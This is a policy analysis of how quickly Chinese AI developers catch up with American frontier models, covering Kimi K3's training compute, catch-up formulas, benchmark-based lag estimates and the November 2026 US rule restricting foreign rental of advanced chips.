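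Suppose, though, that Moonshot did train the base model in Thailand. By Unemployment Labs' central estimate, the run took the equivalent of 5,000 to 7,500 H100s for two to three months. That is 3% to 7% of the chip time that the earlier calculation gave for Grok 4's final run. If Alibaba's 20,000 chips were H800s or H200s, they could have done the same work in two to five weeks at the same efficiency. They would probably have been less efficient, because K3's many experts exchange data constantly and Hopper chips have fast links only within groups of eight. Even at a third of the efficiency, the run would have finished in under four months.

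Losing Thailand alone would therefore probably have delayed K3 by a few months at most. The delay would have been longer if Moonshot already needed Alibaba's chips for other work, and those chips reportedly made up a substantial part of Moonshot's total compute.

Losing every foreign chip at once would have hurt Moonshot far more. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company told The Information that training frontier models on domestic chips was difficult or impossible. That seems too pessimistic, since Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on Chinese chips. But LongCat 2.0 was less capable than K3, so it doesn't show that Moonshot could have trained K3 on Chinese chips.

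Blocking distillation would still have left Moonshot with its base model and design, but Kimi K3 might have been weaker at programming and agent work. It's hard to estimate how long this would have delayed Moonshot without knowing how much it took from Claude.

K3 therefore supports premise 3 mostly independently of premise 1. A follower got close to the frontier with a training run small enough for several routes to supply, so closing one route is unlikely to stop such a model. But K3 doesn't show that the routes could support a run as large as the leading American ones.

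### The chips for K4

Moonshot's next major model should be a harder test. In late July, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that K4 would be significantly larger than K3 and that the company was looking for more Blackwells. Moonshot hasn't published K4's size. If K4 used twice as many weights per token as K3 and trained on twice as much text, its main training run would take four times as much compute. It would need 8,000 to 12,000 Blackwells over the same two to three months, which is more computing power than Alibaba's 20,000 chips would provide if they were H200s.

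A later report, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), suggests how hard it is to find that many inside China. According to financing documents seen by Bloomberg, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 B300 servers in the western city of Qingyang for $64.8 million, which Bloomberg estimated was about 350% above the American rate. The servers' owner, Lingmeixin, described itself as a drone distributor and had bought them from a company that mainly sold liquor. The documents don't show where that company got them.

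Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin. After Bloomberg asked about the deal, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records. Nvidia and Super Micro said they did no business with the firms involved.

The deal came too late to explain K3, and it was small. At the usual eight chips per server, it covered 256 B300s, so Moonshot would need between 31 and 47 such deals to assemble the cluster in the K4 example. ByteDance's reported plan with Aolani in Malaysia involved 36,000 Blackwells in a single arrangement. If K4 is as large as Moonshot reportedly wants, renting abroad will matter much more than it did for K3, and BIS has since restricted such rentals.

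## How quickly followers catch up

Kimi K3 came out about five months after the American model it most nearly matched on Epoch AI's capability index. Since 2023, Chinese developers have taken between four months and a year and a half to match leading American models. These lags easily fit Premise 5, which is that followers reach a capability within a few years. But the record covers only models that American companies chose to release, and AGI might be different.

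### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

The cost of training a model of a given quality falls every year, because researchers find better methods and chips do more work for the money. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two trends. Hardware converts an investment i into a number of operations, and algorithms convert those operations into performance p:

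p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. Training a program to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the price fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year.

This improvement reduces the money needed to reach a given capability, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). It also means the same money buys a better model, which helps the richest developer as much as anyone (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues conclude that capabilities spread, but the largest investors keep their lead by reaching new ones first.

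The lead shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that even a huge budget could barely improve them.

The basic model also assumes that everyone benefits equally from the improvements. Chinese developers probably get most of the gains in algorithms, since so much research is public, but they get less of the gain in hardware. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, but a company that smuggles its chips or pays several times the American rent gets less computing power per dollar. For China, it therefore makes more sense to measure computing in operations than in dollars.

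### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose the leader reaches some capability with a certain amount of compute. The amount needed then falls by a factor g each year, and the follower has 1/k of the original amount. The follower can train an equally good model once g^t = k, which happens after

t = ln k / ln g years.

With k = 10 and g = 3, that takes about 2.1 years. If the follower's own compute also grows by a factor h each year, the time falls to

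t = ln k / (ln g + ln h).

With h = 2.5, the follower needs about 1.1 years. The Institute for Progress forecasts something closer to a doubling for China, which gives 1.3 years.

Estimates of g vary a lot. Pilz and colleagues cite research on image recognition that implies about 1.7 for 2012 to 2019, and a later study that implies 2.5 for the decade to 2022. A common estimate for language models up to 2023 is 2.8. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the figure had reached about 4. Moonshot claims that K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which was a year older, and this implies 2.5 for that one company.

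The table shows how many years the follower needs for several values of g. A k of 16 is the Institute for Progress's estimate of the American advantage in training compute.

| g | k = 10, follower's compute fixed | k = 10, growing 2.5-fold a year | k = 16, fixed | k = 16, growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
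| 30 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The catch-up time depends heavily on g when the follower's compute is fixed, but isn't very sensitive to it when that compute is growing. It also depends only weakly on k, because k enters through a logarithm. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs only twice as long as one with a tenth.

Some comparisons suggest a g of 30, though that looks absurdly high. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic used 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Nine months later, Google's Gemma 3 scored about the same with less than a tenth as many operations. But the estimate for Claude is speculative, and Gemma 3's figure leaves out the training of a larger Google model from which it partly learned. Comparing Gemma 3 with GPT-4, which was two years older and somewhat weaker, gives a g of at least 3.

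Chinese developers have also caught up faster than g = 3 would imply. Epoch AI estimates, again speculatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5. That is about 16 times what Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the best Chinese models of late 2025. With k = 16, g = 3 and compute growing 2.5-fold a year, a Chinese developer should have needed 1.4 years to match GPT-5. One did it in under eight months, which would require g to be nearly 30.

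Ordinary progress in algorithms probably doesn't explain that. One likely reason is that followers copy. If distillation cut the required compute to a third, k would fall from 10 to 3.3, and the 1.1 years in the first example would become about seven months. Followers also benefit from knowing which ideas have already worked. But the compute estimates may be wrong, and the tests may overstate what followers' models can do, and the formula can't separate these explanations.

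Secrecy would delay followers. If the leader kept its new training methods secret for six months, a follower with fixed compute would catch up six months later than it otherwise would. A follower whose compute was growing 2.5-fold a year would be delayed by only about three months (with g = 3), because it could partly make up for worse methods with more chips.

The formula gives the lag for a fixed capability, so it omits the leader's later growth. But if the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's, the lag is longer for later capabilities. Suppose the leader's training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the historical rate McGuire reported, and the follower's grows 2.5-fold. For a capability that the leader reaches three years from now, k would be 47 instead of 10, and the lag would be 1.9 years instead of 1.1. Pilz and colleagues similarly note that the largest investors have raised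 their spending faster than others, which widens the gap.

### How far behind Chinese models have been

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then uses models' scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model, finds the latest leading American model it had matched to within one point, and counts back to when that level was the American best. Between 2023 and December 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It ranged from four to 14 months, and the longest was the wait for a Chinese model as good as GPT-4.

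The table uses Epoch AI's scores as of September 1, 2026 to measure how long Chinese developers took to match each of several American models. The third column applies the one-point tolerance, and the fourth requires an equal or higher score.

| American model | Released | Months until a Chinese model came within one point | Months until one equaled or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 15 | 18 |
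| o1-mini | September 2024 | 4 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 5 | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 5 | 5 |

(The figure for GPT-4 is 15 months here and 14 in Epoch AI's own comparison because the index has since changed slightly.)

This table is the most direct evidence for premise 5, because each row concerns a fixed level of capability. But it leaves out models that no Chinese developer had matched. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, was still ahead six months later, though K3 missed the one-point tolerance by just 0.2 points. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 were further ahead.

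Measured from the release of the latest American model matched, the average lag from January through August 2026 was again about seven months. It was longest in late March, at nearly ten months, and shortest on the day K3 came out, at just over five. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That would be a poor result for China, but the lag was about that long in late March.

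A lag measured this way grows daily until a better Chinese model appears, then drops suddenly, and a tiny difference in scores can change it by weeks. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 1.04 points below Gemini 3 Pro. That just missed the tolerance, so its lag came to eight months. If it had scored 0.04 points higher, the lag would have been seven months.

### The US government's tests

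The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, uses a method borrowed from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks chosen in advance, covering hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier and roughly level with GPT-5. Epoch AI's scores also place V4 Pro next to GPT-5, although some of the two groups' benchmarks overlap.

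Judging by CAISI's ratings, an eight-month lag can make a considerable practical difference. CAISI rated V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, at 1,260. Every 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 93% of the time.

The lag was shorter for GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. A country's lag can therefore differ by capability, and a government worried about cyberattacks would care most about the four-month lag in hacking.

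### Open-weight and European models

Most leading Chinese models have open weights and the best American ones don't, so comparing open models with closed ones is partly a comparison of Chinese models with American ones. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) measured a four-month gap between open and closed models for January through May 2026. An earlier Epoch AI study found a three-month gap for 2023 to October 2025.

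The four-month figure depends on a generous test, in which Edwards and Emberson counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When they required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag was six months. The longer figure fits better with the average gap they found, eight ECI points, because the frontier advances about 14 points a year and takes nearly seven months to gain eight. The British government's testing institute, as cited by The Decoder, estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

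European companies are a useful comparison because they can buy the chips that Chinese companies can't. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, put them six to 12 months behind the frontier. The gap may have widened since then. Mistral, a French company, released Medium 3.5 in April 2026. Epoch AI scored it about the same as OpenAI's o1, which was 16 months older. The best Chinese models that month were less than seven months behind.

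Permission to buy chips is not enough to keep up. A company also needs the money to buy them and people who know how to use them, and Negele and colleagues find Europe short of both. So premise 5 can be true of China without being true of most countries. A leader that loses exclusivity may lose it to one rival rather than to the world, at least until that rival publishes its weights.

### Why the measurements may mislead

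Some benchmarks have become too easy to show which model is better. On three mathematics tests in CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99%, about the same as GPT-5.5. But on PortBench, a test CAISI keeps private in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, deliberately or by training on text that contains the questions. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested that V4 Pro was two months behind American models, while CAISI's suggested a lag of eight months. Zhipu described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. American developers choose flattering tests too. CAISI is part of the US government and has an interest in showing that America is ahead, but it committed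 to its tests before seeing the results, and developers can't easily prepare for the private ones.

The choice of index matters almost as much. Just after K3's launch, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated its lag on two indexes. K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agents and short programming tasks. It was between four and five months behind on the ECI, based on preliminary scores. The pseudonymous author argues that the Artificial Analysis index is a guide to everyday usefulness rather than general ability, which seems right.

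Percentages are even less helpful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had closed "almost completely", and The Next Web (2026) gave the report's figure as 2.7%. If this is a difference in ratings on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, the percentage means little, because the zero point of those ratings is arbitrary. At a rating of 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader's answer roughly 56% of the time. This shows that casual users barely notice the difference, but it is weak evidence of who is ahead on hard problems. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3% as the lowest on record. Since 2.7% is lower, the two figures probably don't measure the same thing.

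All these comparisons also leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, according to scaling01, who estimates its ECI at 161. The first public model to score that high, GPT-5.5 Pro, came out two months later. The time China takes to reach 161 should therefore be counted from February, not April. Unreleased models make the American lead larger than it looks, though they don't change K3's measured lag, because K3 scored far below 161. From the trend, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, more than a year after Anthropic's staff could use it. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, although they have generally been eager to publish.

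A benchmark score also doesn't show how dependable a model is. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. K3 has the capability in one sense, but at these rates a user would need about 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success, compared with two for the best American model.

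The follower's only clear advantage is cost. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. In September 2025, NIST had found DeepSeek's models behind on both cost and performance, so the cost advantage emerged quickly. A cheap model that is eight months old may be worth more to many businesses than an expensive new one.

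Most of the other problems make the lag look shorter than it is, so the true average for Chinese models is probably somewhat more than seven months, perhaps closer to nine or ten counting unreleased American models. That is still well under "a few years".

### The same lag can mean a larger gap

A seven-month lag is a larger gap in capability when the frontier is moving quickly. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose by six points a year among models that didn't reason at length, and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. (An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and put it at 90%.) A follower seven months behind would have trailed by 3.5 points at the old pace and trails by about eight at the new one. If the pace doubled again, it would trail by about 16.

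China's lag behind American models has already shrunk in time while growing in capability. When DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, it was about 14 months behind GPT-4's release but only three points below the best American model. K3 was five months behind and five points below. The comparison is rough because a point may not mean the same at 160 as at 125.

According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a leader seven months ahead can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as its follower can. If the doubling took eight months, the same lead would mean tasks only 1.8 times as long.

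If AI made AI research much faster, a seven-month lead could matter far more than it does now, though a larger gap doesn't keep capabilities exclusive for longer.

### Whether AGI would follow the pattern

The record supports premise 5 well for the kind of model that American companies have released since 2023. At least one Chinese developer matched each leading American model from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 Codex, usually in well under a year, despite export controls. Someone who expected AGI to be another model in this series could reasonably expect a Chinese equivalent within a year or so.

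That record is short, though, and the cases aren't independent, because they all involve language models, the same few Chinese companies and much the same methods. The largest change of method was the move to reasoning models. China followed it in about four months, but it had OpenAI's public release to learn from. A company that reached AGI and kept it secret would not give followers that help.

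AGI might also need a much larger training run than today's models. With k = 100, g = 2.5 and compute growing 2.5-fold a year, a follower would need 2.5 years to catch up. If its compute stopped growing, it would need five years. In a very bad case for the follower, with k = 1,000, g = 1.7 and no compute growth, it would need 13 years. The leader could lengthen any of these times by keeping its training methods secret.

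Followers do best on public benchmarks and worst on private or demanding ones, such as PortBench and the simulated network attack. AGI would have to do most intellectual work dependably, including work that no benchmark covers, so a follower might match the benchmark scores of the leader's AGI some time before it could do the same jobs.

A lag of a few years still seems more likely than a decade, because even pessimistic values of g give a short lag as long as the follower's compute keeps growing. If the leader could stop that growth, g would matter much more, and the record since 2023 would be a poor guide.

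## Whether the leader can close the routes

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 but did not restrict renting them abroad until November 2026. That four-year gap is weak evidence for premise 6, that the leader cannot close the routes in time, because the government barely tried for most of it. BIS's new rule is the first serious attempt to close the rental route. It will probably make very large clusters hard to rent openly, but it does not cover data centers in the United States. Even ending all foreign rentals would probably delay a Chinese developer by only a few months to a year and a half.

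### Two attempts that lapsed

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Commerce mainly wanted to identify these customers, not block them. It never finalized the rule.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, went much further. It extended licensing for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some of the most advanced closed models. Many buyers could still get a modest number of chips without a license. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* puts the yearly limit at 26.9 million TPP per recipient, or about 1,700 H100s.

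The Diffusion Rule addressed rented computing by controlling the export of finished models. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. tightens controls on advanced computing chips and global AI diffusion* (2025), a cloud company could in some cases be aiding and abetting a violation if a customer trained a controlled model on its chips and exported it. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to do so.

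BIS abandoned the rule shortly before companies had to comply. In November 2026 it formally withdrew most of it, including the control on model weights, as Morrison Foerster reports. Commerce can still restrict a particular model by writing to its developer, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in 2026.

### What BIS now requires

Under the new rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, BIS regulates the chips on their way to the data center rather than redefining renting as an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, this approach narrows the 2009 opinion without overturning it.

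A server maker needs a license to ship Nvidia chips to a neocloud in Norway if it knows, or thinks it highly probable, that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to or for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide, and a seller can't avoid it by building the chips into a foreign-made server.

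An operator can't stay under the limit just by dividing its chips among several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as one system.

The rule also covers later changes of use. If the neocloud buys chips for Norwegian customers and later rents them to ByteDance, it needs a license for the change, even though the chips don't move. The same applies to a company that bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

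Data centers that already provided more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but a weaker one to an operator that has the chips it needs and a Chinese tenant with two years left on its contract.

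Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Oracle could therefore probably still bring chips into Johor without a license, but not if it intended to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to ByteDance.

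Companies could build new data centers in countries that aren't on the list. Aolani, for example, plans to install chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027. Shipments to Malaysia will need licenses under the country rule, but shipments to the Philippines will need them only if enough of the computing power is for Chinese companies.

The rule also addresses the gap in chip manufacturing that McGuire pointed out in May. A manufacturer such as TSMC must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip. BIS has now given manufacturers fewer ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is headquartered.

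### How small the limit is

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s. For the newer GB300, the limit is only 200 chips, which would fill fewer than three racks. Those 200 chips equal 500 H100-equivalents, so the limit is tighter for newer hardware. BIS set the limit at less than half of the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance, though that allowance applied to the chips a company could receive, while the new limit applies to the computing power it can offer to Chinese customers.

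A cluster of 758 H100s is less than 1% of the 100,000 needed to train a model like Grok 4 in about 100 days. The table shows how long earlier training runs would take on the largest cluster allowed without a license, based on the estimates of computing power above.

| Training run | Time on 758 H100s | Time on 200 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 5 months | 8 months |
| Kimi K3, main run | 13 to 30 months | 20 to 45 months |
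| Grok 4 | 36 years | 55 years |
| Extrapolated run, late 2026 | 245 years | 370 years |

A developer could still train a model like V3, but that model is two years old. A run like K3's would take so long that better models would appear before it finished. If Moonshot did train K3 on GB300s in Thailand, the owner would now need a license to supply even about a tenth of those chips.

The limit may eventually look too low. A GB300 rack has about 4.3 million TPP, so a future rack three times as powerful would exceed the limit on its own. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster considers the limit a key subject for comment.

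### Cases that test the rule

A Chinese developer could rent a little computing power from each of many unrelated providers. But to replace the million or so H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent, those companies would need to rent up to the limit of 758 H100s at more than 1,300 data centers, or up to the limit for GB300s at about 2,000. The limit appears to apply to all of a data center's Chinese customers combined, so several tenants at one site would have to share it.

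A large training run would be hard to split across dozens of sites, but a developer could use the sites separately for small experiments, for answering users' questions, or for generating the many attempts that a model needs in training by trial and error. The developer might also network the sites itself. They could then count as linked data centers, but each owner might see only one modest customer. Tan warns that foreign developers could divide frontier training between clusters to hide its total size.

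A tenant could also hide its parent. BIS requires robust checks on customers, including on indirect ownership or control, and the phrase "to or for" should cover a Singaporean company that rents chips on behalf of a Chinese one. But as the Megaspeed case showed, a company can have close Chinese connections and no obvious Chinese parent. A developer whose founders moved its headquarters to Singapore might not count as Chinese under the rule, even if most of its engineers stayed in Beijing.

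Chips in the United States are a larger gap, because renting them out involves no export for BIS to license. Tan predicted in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent American ones. The companies would risk more surveillance and could lose access quickly, but one with no other way to get 100,000 chips might accept those risks. The US government could presumably find other powers to stop them, since the chips' owners are under its jurisdiction.

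Using a chip designed outside the United States would usually not get around American export controls, because the foreign direct product rule reaches nearly every advanced factory outside China. Chips made in China are the exception in practice. BIS warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without permission, but the United States would have difficulty enforcing this against a data center that buys nothing from American suppliers. For now, Huawei has few chips to spare for foreign customers.

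Another exception covers commercial recommenders, presumably the systems that choose which videos or products to show people. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which needs many chips to run TikTok. Some of those chips could train a language model when traffic was low, so someone would have to check how they were being used.

### Legal authority

It is not entirely clear that BIS has the power to regulate renting. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington research organization, argues that Congress should settle the question because BIS has repeatedly said that cloud services are outside its controls. Tan thought that BIS could already restrict foreign data centers by attaching conditions to chip exports but had chosen not to. BIS essentially took Tan's approach in the November rule.

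The approach is strongest for chips that haven't shipped, because an exporter clearly needs BIS's permission and BIS can consider how the buyer will use them. It is weaker for chips already abroad. BIS can point out that the law covers a transfer to a new use within the same country, but an owner could reply that the use hasn't changed, because the chips still provide a cloud service, and that BIS said for 17 years that such a service was not an export.

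BIS also made claims, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable", about the legal status of data centers that had already served Chinese companies. An operator that stopped these rentals immediately could therefore still worry about penalties for earlier ones. Lawsuits would be difficult because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. Commerce used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the rule without asking for comments first.

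The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. According to Latham & Watkins, the House of Representatives passed it on January 12, 2026. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Mondaq's *House passes Remote Access Security Act* lists the new bill's Senate sponsors as Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

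The act would cover data centers inside the United States as well as abroad, so it would fill the largest gap in BIS's rule. But it would only give BIS the authority, and BIS would still have to write regulations.

The House and Senate also disagree on what counts as remote access. Under the Senate's text, BIS could regulate the rental of basic computing infrastructure, on which a customer installs its own software. IAPS points out that a developer could avoid such regulation by using a managed service, in which the cloud company also supplies the training software. It recommends covering those services too.

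The House's definition is much broader and seems to include finished software that people use over the internet. It would let BIS control who may use an American AI model, and so restrict distillation. BIS's present authority to do this is uncertain. Commerce relied on controls meant for military intelligence when it required a license to provide Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. Anthropic shut off access, though IAPS found it unclear whether those controls covered people using the models remotely.

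### Whether Washington will enforce it

Enforcement will depend on the Commerce Department, whose commitment other officials have questioned. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own rule. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Tang reports that President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

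BIS also has a great deal of new work reviewing applications for five more countries, deciding which existing rentals may continue and checking what customers say about their ownership. Government auditors already thought it was struggling to enforce the controls on hardware. If it approves applications quickly, it may miss hidden Chinese tenants, but slow reviews will delay data centers that have nothing to do with China.

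The rule might not last, either. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that BIS issued it just as Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping, and that Trump often announces technology restrictions or threats before such meetings. In 2025 BIS suspended its rule on companies half owned by listed firms after China restricted rare-earth exports. Chinese officials may reasonably think they can negotiate an end to this rule too.

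### How companies and Singapore responded

Some of the industry began to change before BIS acted. Nvidia reportedly set a 49% cap on Chinese business, and one reaction quoted in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) was that "it will definitely hurt business".

*China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026), published in The Business Times on November 12, reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent more capacity abroad because they feared that the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive would lead to new restrictions. Three people familiar with the matter said that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in capacity and that other companies had contacted data center operators. Smaller developers were considering doing the same.

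Rushing to sign probably didn't help tenants much. Even if a contract was signed before November 19, the owner still needs a license for chips that arrive later, and a tenant already using its chips is safe only until February. Signing early may have helped tenants more in getting chips at all, since owners had other customers waiting.

Sellers then went further than the law required. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a CNBC report on November 26 that sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese companies. The rule allows up to 12 million TPP without a license, and Nvidia's own cap allowed 49% of the business. But while chips are scarce, a seller can sell to someone else, so it gains little from working out whether a neocloud is just under the limit. It could also face penalties if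 it should have known that the neocloud was over the limit.

If the refusals last, they could close the rental route more thoroughly than BIS could alone. But they will also give Chinese tenants more reason to hide who they are, and they affect only new chips, so a neocloud that doesn't plan to expand can ignore them.

Singapore's government responded cautiously. Two ministries were studying the rule (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026), and the government was discussing the details with American officials (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). The government said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to violate other countries' laws, but that statement doesn't commit it to enforcing the American rule. American officials will need help with enforcement because they can't freely search a data center in another country. The joint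 inspection of Megaspeed in 2025 suggests that Singapore may help in serious cases.

### Checking customers

A cloud company can ask a customer for ownership records, trace its payments and check where its engineers log in. Customers can evade these checks, and Tan mentions anonymous shell companies and virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be connecting from somewhere else.

A customer can't hide from its provider how many chips it is renting, so the provider can use the size of an order to decide which customers to check more closely. At Datasection's Sydney price, 200 Blackwells would bring in about $6 million a year, and a $50,000 investigation of the customer would cost less than 1% of that. The provider could ask who owns the company, who is paying and why a firm with 20 employees needs a cluster. It wouldn't have to ask these questions of a small business renting eight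 chips.

Tan similarly proposes strict checks on companies tied to the Entity List and an audit whenever a customer exceeds a set amount of computing power. BIS would review only the clusters large enough to train a frontier model. This would cost less than checking every customer. But it would miss a developer that divides its work among small providers, unless those providers or a government compared their customer lists.

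A neocloud that gets most of its revenue from one tenant also has a strong incentive to accept that tenant's explanation. Fines or the loss of future chips could change this. But for a company that borrowed heavily to build a data center, losing its main tenant might be a more immediate danger than a U.S. investigation.

### Checking where the chips are

Customer checks do little to stop smuggling, since a smuggler can claim to be the one using the chips. An alternative is to have each chip prove its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

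Timing a chip's replies can limit where it could be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a server in Johor receives a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip must be within 500 kilometers. A reply from Beijing would take at least 45 milliseconds. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location, because the network might be busy.

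Such a test could have exposed the alleged deception in the Supermicro case, in which inspectors saw a warehouse of non-working replicas, because a replica has no chip that can sign the answer. A smuggler could still disconnect the chips or try to extract their keys, but if a thousand chips stopped responding at once, the seller would have good reason to visit.

Nvidia reportedly requires cloud providers to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia can require this of companies that want its support, but smugglers don't need to be official partners. Tang reports that some senators want to go further and have the Commerce Department track AI chips itself.

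Location checks can't detect forbidden renting, because a chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia is where its owner said it would be. A government that wants to close both routes therefore has to check data centers' customers as well as the location of chips.

### The case for leaving renting open

Tan gives several reasons for the United States to tolerate renting. American intelligence agencies can learn about Chinese developers from American cloud companies. Washington can threaten to cut off rented chips in a crisis, but the threat can work only once. Cloud companies and chipmakers also earn money from Chinese customers, who might otherwise switch to Chinese chips sooner.

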